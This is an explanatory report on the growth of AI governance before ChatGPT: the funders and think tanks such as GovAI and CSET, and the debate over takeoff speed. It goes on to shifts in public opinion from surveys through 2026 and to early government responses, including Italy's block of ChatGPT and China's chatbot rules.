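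GovAI was a small group, reporting five full-time researchers and more than ten research outputs for the year at the end of 2018. The Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with extreme risks, had given it $276,000, and Open Philanthropy had awarded £13.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole. Two of GovAI's reports were on subjects that require no view about superhuman AI. One, which more than fifty media outlets covered, was about how criminals and hostile governments might misuse AI, and the other, by Jeffrey Ding, was about China's AI strategy.

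Dafoe's (2018) research agenda for the field, *AI Governance*, discusses takeoff speed at some length. Dafoe asks readers to imagine that the staff of a leading AI company see profound progress ahead. With a big push, they could probably develop superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or engineering within 6 to 24 months, but they do not know which abilities will come first or how to make the systems safe. Dafoe describes the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario, along with all the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

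Dafoe left open how fast takeoff would be. Transformative abilities might arrive suddenly, or they might arrive gradually over decades, which would make them easier to anticipate and govern. The agenda deals with this question first because the answer affects what is worth studying. If most of the important abilities will appear at the same explosive moment, there is little point in working out their order.

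Dafoe listed several ways in which progress could be sudden. AI might speed up AI research, for example, or investment might rise sharply. Progress might also depend on several inputs and be limited by the scarcest one, which Dafoe wrote as *f*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*). Suppose computing power (*Y*) and data (*Z*) have built up over many years to a level of 1, while the quality of the algorithms (*X*) is still at 0. Progress is then 0, and the idle computing power and data are an overhang. A breakthrough that raises *X* to 1 takes progress from 0 to 1 all at once, and people who had been watching only the results would have had no warning.

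Dafoe named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as proponents of rapid and general progress. The sceptics included Hanson, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, and Christiano, whose *Takeoff speeds* had come out six months earlier. Dafoe thought most mainstream writers implicitly agreed with the sceptics, because technology usually improves gradually, unevenly and in many places at once.

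So Dafoe, who headed the best-known AI governance group, knew Christiano's argument by 2018 and considered the question important. But he had started the group in 2016 and finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017, before Christiano published the essay. The agenda's opening scenario could appeal to people who expected a fast takeoff as a reason for governance work, and much of its research on surveillance, jobs and war could appeal to those who expected a slow one.

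The agenda's questions about politics include when various people would become concerned about AI, and what their "AI Sputnik" moments might be. The Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in 1957, and the United States responded by greatly expanding its space programme and science education. So in 2018 at least one governance researcher thought a visible jump in AI capability might set off a political reaction, and wanted somebody to study it.

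Dafoe leaned further towards gradual scenarios in a 2020 essay for effective altruists. It said that AI governance was worth funding whether people cared mainly about current policy or the long-term future. Dafoe stressed, more than some others with a long-term outlook, that people should also prepare for more conventional kinds of AI development, such as an economy with many AI systems and no dominant one, or AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. The essay is an example of gradualist thinking in AI governance before ChatGPT, but it came four years after the group began.

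GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, but the university would not allow a joint appointment, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Ben Garfinkel took over as acting director. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. GovAI was influential among people who already cared about advanced AI, but it was very small by Washington standards.

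### Jason Matheny and CSET

By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had awarded about $102 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. This was more than thirty times what it had given directly to GovAI. The first grant, in January 2019, was $55 million over five years, and two more followed in 2021. The university announced the centre on February 28, 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

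Matheny's public explanation, given in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, was that officials wanted far more analysis of AI policy than anyone was producing. He also said that technologists and policymakers often overlooked the details of each other's fields. He had good evidence of the demand for analysis, having co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 strategic plan for AI research and become a member of Congress's new AI commission.

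Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the center in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Its staff expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research continued to progress quickly. They thought such action could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details nobody could yet foresee, so policymakers would need good information and advice. The staff also believed that American security officials focused too much on staying technologically ahead. In their view, a lead over China would not prevent accidents, and pursuing it could set off an arms race or tempt a country to strike first.

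Of the founding documents, this one comes closest to the argument that the commenter attributes to gradualists. Open Philanthropy expected AI to improve visibly and governments to take an interest, and it wanted well-informed advisers to be in place when they did. But the document does not mention takeoff. Someone who believed that AI would advance for ten years and then suddenly become superhuman could have made the same grant for the same reasons. So could someone who doubted that superhuman AI was possible and only wanted the Pentagon to buy safer software.

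The staff again worried about acting too early, because advice on such a speculative subject might not be useful yet and CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI. They relied on Matheny to communicate carefully.

By August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former staff worked at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Matheny also moved to the White House that year, and became head of RAND in 2022. Advisers who had spent years thinking about extreme risks from AI could therefore influence American technology policy before ChatGPT. But most of what CSET published was about topics such as computer chips, talent and Chinese research, which interested policymakers in Washington anyway.

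### Preparing for a later opportunity

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's governance grantmaking, explained the thinking behind it in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (December 2020), which opens with the origins of the Nunn–Lugar programme. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had paid for a group of experts to study what might happen to the weapons. Ash Carter, one of the experts, presented the findings to senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with their staff. Within about a month the senators had built a consensus.

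This is the kind of policy window Kingdon described. Muehlhauser claimed only that this kind of work can have a very large effect, not that AI risk resembles loose nuclear weapons. He did not mention takeoff speed in the post.

Muehlhauser's main difficulty was not knowing what to propose. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might bring economic growth and more cooperative politics, or it might leave less time to solve the safety problems. Muehlhauser called this sign uncertainty, meaning that a funder can't tell whether an achievement would be good or bad, and he showed how it makes a grant less valuable. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.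 If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

Open Philanthropy therefore funded research, training and institutions that might be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance, and judged that 22 were almost entirely for it. The recipients included security think tanks, universities and a scholarship programme.

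The list contains some evidence of gradualist influence. In 2016 Open Philanthropy funded Hanson and AI Impacts, both of which also appear on Dafoe's list of sceptics about sudden progress. It was therefore funding research on gradual scenarios very early, though it also supported Bostrom's institute from 2017 onwards. If people who expected gradual progress helped to create the field, the grants support crediting Hanson and Grace at least as much as Christiano.

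In 2021, Muehlhauser told fellow effective altruists more frankly that most of the governance money had gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share the funder's concern for the very long term and might never have heard of it. He said he had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field, and that they agreed on very little and disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely.

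Muehlhauser advised people to prepare for a future "crunch time", when the most important decisions would be made. If one came before 2100, he guessed it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between 2 and 15 years. Officials in the United States, China and a few other places would make many of the decisions, along with the leading technology companies. Until then, people could build credibility in those governments and companies. Open Philanthropy also set up a fellowship that year to help people enter American technology policy, including people who knew little about policymaking.

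A crunch time of several years does not require a slow takeoff. Governments could spend ten years making crucial decisions about AI that is still fairly weak, and takeoff could then be over in a week. Muehlhauser's advice would be equally good in that case, provided the decisions came before takeoff. But the advice does depend on some warning that important AI is coming. Someone who expected superhuman AI to appear without warning would have little reason to spend ten years rising through a government department.

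### The Future of Life Institute and Britain's AI strategy

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It became widely known the following year, when Elon Musk gave it $10 million to distribute to AI safety researchers. The institute also invited proposals for an AI policy centre, which might study what policies were possible and whether they should apply to software, hardware or particular projects.

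In 2017 the institute published the Asilomar AI Principles, which it had drawn up with researchers at a conference in California. One principle calls for strict controls on AI systems that could rapidly increase in quality or number by improving or copying themselves. This founding document for AI governance does address takeoff, but its signatories were worried about a fast takeoff.

The institute's work on the EU's AI Act was more concrete. The European Commission had proposed in April 2021 to regulate AI systems according to their intended purpose. The institute objected that a model such as GPT-3 has no single purpose, so the largest developers might escape the rules while small companies that built products on their models had to comply. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, added the first text on general-purpose AI, which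 largely exempted such systems. France then took over the chair and in May 2022 proposed giving the developers of general-purpose AI some real duties. So lawmakers already had draft wording on general-purpose AI when ChatGPT appeared, and they later expanded it into a chapter of the Act. The institute's objection was about products already on the market, and it applied regardless of how fast takeoff might be.

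In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It promised to assess long-term AI safety and to monitor progress in the technology. These commitments were modest, and the document was mainly about making Britain an AI superpower, but it was unusual for any government to mention this risk.

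The strategy does not use the term "takeoff speed", but its view is close to the gradualist one. It says that AI could present many challenges long before full AGI, and that, like the combustion engine and the internet, it could change the world long before any system "wakes up". The government concluded that it should concentrate first on existing AI while keeping watch on the rest. The strategy does not say where this idea came from, and officials could easily have reached it by looking at the AI that already existed.

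### What governments wanted

The other governance measures of the period came from ordinary regulatory and security concerns. Officials gave these reasons for the main ones:

| Measure | Date | Main contents | Officials' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | May 2019 | Non-binding standards on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, with 42 countries signing at the start | Public trust, human rights and economic growth |
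| EU AI Act proposal | April 2021 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities; strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing | Safety, fundamental rights and a single European market |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | Issued December 2021, in force March 2022 | A right to switch off personalised recommendations; a register of algorithms that could sway public opinion | Control of online information, protection of consumers and delivery workers |
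| US chip export controls | October 2022 | Licences for selling China advanced AI chips and equipment for making them | Chinese weapons development, military planning and surveillance |
| China's rules on "deep synthesis" | Issued November 25, 2022, in force January 2023 | Labels on realistic AI-generated media; identity checks on users | Deepfakes, fraud and false news |

Takeoff speed was not part of the official case for any of these, which mostly dealt with AI that people were already using. The Chinese rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) would apply to chatbots like ChatGPT, but they can't have been a reaction to it, because officials published a draft in January 2022 and completed the final version five days before ChatGPT's release.

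The export controls were more forward-looking. Three weeks before they came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced computing. Open Philanthropy's staff had criticised this concern with technological superiority in 2019. CSET had studied the chip supply chain in detail, and some of its former staff were working for Sullivan. People in the AI safety community may therefore have influenced the controls, but the government justified them by citing rivalry with China.

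Military rivalry had also led Congress to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its March 2021 final report, the commission warned that America was not prepared to compete with China in AI and asked for annual government spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026. The commission's work was also governance in the sense that it aimed to steer AI, but its main purpose was to speed up AI development.

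American efforts to restrain AI relied on voluntary guidance. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a risk management framework that companies could choose to follow. NIST circulated drafts in March and August 2022 and published the final version two months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that covered issues such as discrimination, privacy and the right to reach a human being instead of a machine.

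### Present harms and long-term risk

Much of this official work drew on researchers outside the group around GovAI, who studied harm that AI was already doing. In 2017 Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in New York to study the social effects of AI. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying people's sex from photographs were wrong about up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. This field was usually called AI ethics, and its research didn't depend on a theory of takeoff.

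In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas described a "fuzzy split" between people who emphasised near-term problems and people who emphasised long-term ones, and thought both sides exaggerated it. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

Researchers disagreed partly about evidence. When a present-day system pursues the wrong goal in a simple test, some may see a small version of a future catastrophe, while others think the comparison is unjustified. They also disagreed about how probable a danger must be before anyone should act on it. But Stix and Maas considered practical questions more important. People who care about the distant future may ignore today's problems if those problems will have no lasting effect, and policy work on future AI may be a waste of time if that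 AI will be very different from today's.

Stix and Maas answered the first point partly by arguing that AI's effects on surveillance, jobs and war would probably grow as its abilities gradually increased, so a person worried about 2050 had good reason to care about the policies of 2021. This is one of the clearest cases before ChatGPT of using gradual progress to argue for governance work. But they were arguing for cooperation between people who already did such work, rather than for starting it.

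Stix and Maas feared that the division would reduce both groups' influence, because politicians might start to see them as rival lobbies rather than experts. In the early 2000s, a bitter public argument about nanotechnology had reduced a complicated field to two opposing camps. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s had agreed on concrete aims and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas thought the opportunity to influence AI policy was closing, because public attitudes and commercial interests would harden.

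Their solution was an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when people who can't settle a deep disagreement but face an urgent practical problem agree on what to do and leave aside why. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did this despite having very different ideas about where rights come from. In AI policy, someone worried about unfair hiring software and someone worried about human extinction might both support independent testing.

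One reader of *How could AI governance go wrong* doubted that this would work, saying the two groups' priorities were so opposed that it made little sense to group them together. The reader complained that some people from the AI safety side supported rules for narrow AI purely to slow the technology down, not for the reasons that AI ethics researchers gave. One comment does not show that the tactic was common, but it points to a weakness in such agreements. If one group wants fairer software and the other wants more time, they can support the same rule for years and then disagree about whether it has worked.

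## How did public opinion change after ChatGPT?

People became more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release, but very few made it a political priority. The best evidence that worry increased comes from surveys that used the same questions before and after the launch.

### Surveys from before and after

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022 with answers from 1,488 people there in July and August 2023. A polling company set quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers to also match the adult population on education and political orientation.

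Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: identifying fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical treatment and releasing prisoners. Averaged across all seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Most people still preferred some combination of human and AI, but their share fell from 72% to 67%.

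One part of the paper reports that average acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount for four of the seven decisions, while another part says five. The paper also reports that demand for human control rose significantly for five decisions. The other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Acceptance of AI diverged between groups. On a five-point scale, average acceptance of AI in medical diagnosis fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with only a general education but barely moved among graduates (2.97 to 2.92). It fell from 2.57 to 2.32 among women and from 2.94 to 2.80 among men. The gap between language groups grew even more. The share who wanted only humans to decide whether to end a treatment rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Both groups could use the same chatbot, so the technology alone does not explain the gap.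 Baumann and colleagues suspect that French- and German-language media presented AI differently, but they did not analyse the coverage.

The study also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the overall change. It compares two samples taken 17 months apart, and 96% of the second sample had heard of ChatGPT, which left no unexposed group for comparison. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion came out in the same period. Respondents were also told to think of existing systems, such as Siri and Amazon's recommendations, and to ignore film robots. The results would look the same whether people had become warier of those systems or had started picturing a chatbot when they read "AI".

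American surveys give a better idea of the timing. The Pew Research Center has asked six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. These are the percentages in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37 | 45 | 18 |
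| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew's December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch and found hardly any more concern than a year earlier. Concern rose over the next seven and a half months, during which millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released a successor model, GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful systems. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of these events.

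The overall figure has hardly moved since the summer of 2023, although AI has improved a great deal. The latest survey took place about two months after Claude Mythos appeared, and the two-point rise since 2025 could be sampling error. So a visible capability jump does not always change this measure. The question can also miss growing concern, because someone who goes from mildly worried to terrified gives the same answer both times.

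Average concern stayed steady, but it changed sharply in opposite directions among younger and older adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Because young adults' concern rose after ChatGPT was already public, the shock of first seeing it does not fully explain their concern now.

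### More attention, much the same tone

Public attention to AI changed faster than public opinion about it. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) examined English tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence in a random 10% sample of all tweets from May 2020 to April 2023. The number of people posting such tweets was steady until about December 2022, then rose rapidly.

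The researchers used a language model to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and found no long-term trend. Average sentiment improved in early 2023, but mainly because of tweets about cryptocurrency, whose promoters seem to have used a popular hashtag. "Memecoins" and "binance", a crypto exchange, were among the words that best distinguished AI tweets after the launch from earlier ones.

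Miyazaki and colleagues also compared what users posted in the 60 days before and after they first mentioned a tool such as ChatGPT. More of them tweeted about AI afterwards, but in much the same tone.

This is compatible with the surveys. The tweets end in April 2023, about three months before Pew recorded the rise in concern. People who use an #AI hashtag are often promoting something, and a person can enjoy getting ChatGPT to write a rap while worrying about where the technology is heading. The Twitter study by Rauchfleisch and colleagues did find growing criticism, but it looked only at tweets about ChatGPT, and newcomers to the discussion accounted for most of the change. Together with Pew's December 2022 survey, the Twitter evidence suggests that Americans were talking about AI much more within weeks of ChatGPT's release and only became more worried some months later.

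### Agreeing is not the same as caring

Americans also broadly supported AI regulation in 2023, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed that year's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which was nationally representative and included questions about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. People who thought AI was risky or who trusted the government were more likely to favour both measures, while people who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to. The survey provides a baseline for measuring later changes, but it can't show whether Americans already felt this way before ChatGPT.

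Holly Elmore organises PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore remembers the idea of a pause polling very well after the open letter. But when Elmore cited this to AI safety experts in Berkeley as a sign that the public saw the danger, they replied that the issue wasn't salient.

The experts had a point, because poll support for a pause is weak evidence that people care much about the issue. The pollster raises the subject and describes the proposal, and respondents only have to agree.

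Three years later, there was still a large gap between what voters believed about AI and how much they prioritized it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026. 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction without making AI a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These numbers are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

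*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with milder predictions. This German survey asked 1,100 people about 71 things AI might do or cause in the next decade. How positively people rated each one depended almost entirely on the benefits and risks they saw in it, and not significantly on how likely they thought it was.

Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer for it until the court did so in 2022.

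Poll results depend heavily on wording when people have not thought much about the subject. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That is nearly three times the share who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll, but people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

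*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, reports different answers to similar questions. When the firm asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The firm also found that 56% were concerned about a family member losing a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about a family member losing a job at all. Anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second, so mentioning AI seems to have prompted some people to say they were concerned.

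### Does AI matter more to voters than abortion or guns?

By June 2026 Elmore thought salience had caught up, and wrote that Americans "rank AI danger as more important than abortion or guns". The post does not name a poll, but at least two from that spring fit the description.

The most likely source is Blue Rose's March presentation. It ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance, and AI had risen more over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. The presentation includes the wording of most of its questions, but not the one used for this ranking.

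*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology, dismisses the poll as a Democratic messaging exercise. The criticism is fair for several questions. One made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving incentives to tech companies "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". But the poll ranked AI 29th, so the firm was probably not trying to exaggerate AI's importance.

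A poll by Puck, an American news company, tests Elmore's comparison more directly. It gave voters a list of 16 issues and asked which was the "biggest issue facing the country today", then which was the second biggest. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gives the full wording. In the *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% chose artificial intelligence first or second, 2% chose gun rights and 1% chose abortion. Cost of living got 52%, and political corruption 27%.

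Elmore's order is therefore correct, with AI ahead of the other two issues, but hardly anyone chose any of the three. The June poll had 1,012 respondents, so 4% is about 40 people and 2% is about 20. The labels also matter, because someone who wants stricter gun laws might not pick "gun rights", and someone who picks "artificial intelligence" may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills instead of danger.

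AI also overtook abortion partly because attention to abortion had fallen so far. AP-NORC's *2026*, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC about priorities for the coming year, found that 4% of people mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier. In AP-NORC's *State of Facts 2026 Topline* (2026), the share following news about abortion very or extremely closely fell from 41% in summer 2024 to 24% two years later. Downs described this kind of decline in his attention cycle, and it could happen to AI too.

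Few voters name AI when they have to think of an issue themselves. In June 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy got 34%. The results listed climate separately, at 1%, but not AI. Abortion and guns weren't listed separately either, though the pollster may have counted some answers about them under "social" issues, which got 8%.

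AI was still not among voters' leading concerns in the November midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's polling. The economy also came first in Pew's polling, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). Senior congressional staff had expected this. When pollsters for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them that spring which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres.

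Large majorities continued to agree with the critics of AI. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters also wanted new regulations. So regulating AI was a mainstream political position by then. Legislators could vote for it without offending many people, but they had little fear of losing an election if they ignored it.

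### Other reasons for concern

People may have become more worried because of newspaper coverage as well as from seeing what ChatGPT could do. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who compared headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found more coverage of AI afterwards, with a more anxious tone, especially in regional papers. But the papers were reacting to ChatGPT, so their coverage is better seen as one way the launch affected opinion than as a separate cause.

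The effect of warnings from prominent people is harder to assess. The open letter appeared in March 2023, between the two Pew surveys that show the big rise in concern, so it could have contributed. Elmore reports that in June 2026 Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". Yet Pew's overall figure later that month was almost the same as in 2023. Perhaps such warnings mostly reach people who are already concerned, or take longer to have an effect.

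AI use has spread quickly. By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that 21% of workers used AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024. Overall, concern has not fallen as use has spread, which suggests that using AI does not generally reassure people. Some users may still find it reassuring. On Twitter, Miyazaki and colleagues found that people in occupations more exposed to AI tended to be more positive about it. Illustrators were the main exception, because they objected to companies training image generators on their work without permission.

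Fear for jobs fits the recent trend among young adults better. Pew found that 73% of people under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. Among all adults, the figure rose from 64% to 71%. Respondents had recent examples, since Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on a single day in April 2026 and cited their spending on AI. The Argument's poll also supports this explanation. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI. However, job fears were already among the main reasons for concern in 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

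Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have given people something local to object to. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed having one in their community. Americans seem to think that data centres are good for the economy but bad for the quality of life, according to The Daily Signal. This opposition could grow even if AI stopped improving. It also lets politicians respond to anger about AI by restricting where companies build data centres, without restricting what companies train in them.

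## How did governments respond in the year after ChatGPT?

Italy acted first. Four months after ChatGPT's release, its data protection authority used existing privacy law to block the chatbot. China drafted rules for similar products soon afterwards. Late in 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of AI, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Only the Italian and Chinese measures placed duties on companies before the end of the year.

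The table counts days from November 30, 2022.

| Event | Date in 2023 | Day | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter circulates | March 29 | 119 | None |
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | March 30 | 120 | EU privacy law |
| China publishes draft rules | April 11 | 132 | Cybersecurity, data and privacy laws |
| Senate hearing | May 16 | 167 | Congressional oversight, which creates no duties |
| Extinction-risk statement | May 30 | 181 | None |
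| China's rules take effect | August 15 | 258 | As for the draft |
| US executive order | October 30 | 334 | Defense Production Act; the president's control of federal agencies |
| Bletchley summit | November 1–2 | 336–337 | None |
| Deal on the EU AI Act | December 8 | 373 | EU power to make law for the single market |

### Italy's block

On March 20, 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then opened an urgent investigation. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) mentions months of heavy media coverage as well as the leak, so ChatGPT's fame probably helped prompt the investigation.

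The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 58(2)(f) allows a national authority to limit or ban a company's use of personal data, so the Garante did not need a law about AI. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check whether users were at least 13.

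The order covered only the data of people in Italy, but Il Foglio (2023) noted that in practice OpenAI would have to block access to ChatGPT there. The newspaper described the decision as a reminder that Europe already regulated AI through its privacy law. OpenAI complied almost at once.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an emergency procedure that gave the four-member board a month to confirm it. The board did so on April 8. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU at the time. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that any national authority can act against such a company, whereas a company with an EU base deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has that base.

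Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by April 30 to get the block lifted. Those seven included explaining how it used personal data for training, letting people object or ask for corrections, and asking users in Italy their age. The other two were a plan for stricter age checks and a publicity campaign in the Italian media. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that ChatGPT returned on April 28. The block had lasted about four weeks, and none of the conditions limited what OpenAI's models could do.

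The investigation continued, and European privacy authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not running the publicity campaign. Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority, which had recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary in February 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

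### China's rules for chatbots

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) on April 11, 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. A 2026 analysis of regulatory delays puts the gap at about 170 days, but that would be around May 19, after the public comment period had closed.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The draft was aimed at Chinese companies hurrying to launch their own chatbots. Baidu had presented one in March, and Alibaba announced another on the day the draft came out.

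The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. In July, seven agencies issued a milder final version. They asked companies to take effective steps to improve their data, dropped the retraining deadline, and exempted AI not offered to the public. Output still had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion needed a security assessment. The rules also helped companies launch products. At the end of August, two weeks after the rules took effect, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public with official approval.

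China's agencies relied on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and reused the register they had created for recommendation algorithms. The rules on deep synthesis had already taken effect on January 10, 41 days after ChatGPT's release, so China had some binding rules for chatbots well before Italy acted.

### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's letter began circulating the same week as the Italian block. It is dated March 22, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, signed on March 29. The Garante issued its order the next day, but its reasons were all about personal data and children, so there is no sign the letter influenced it.

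The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. It quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

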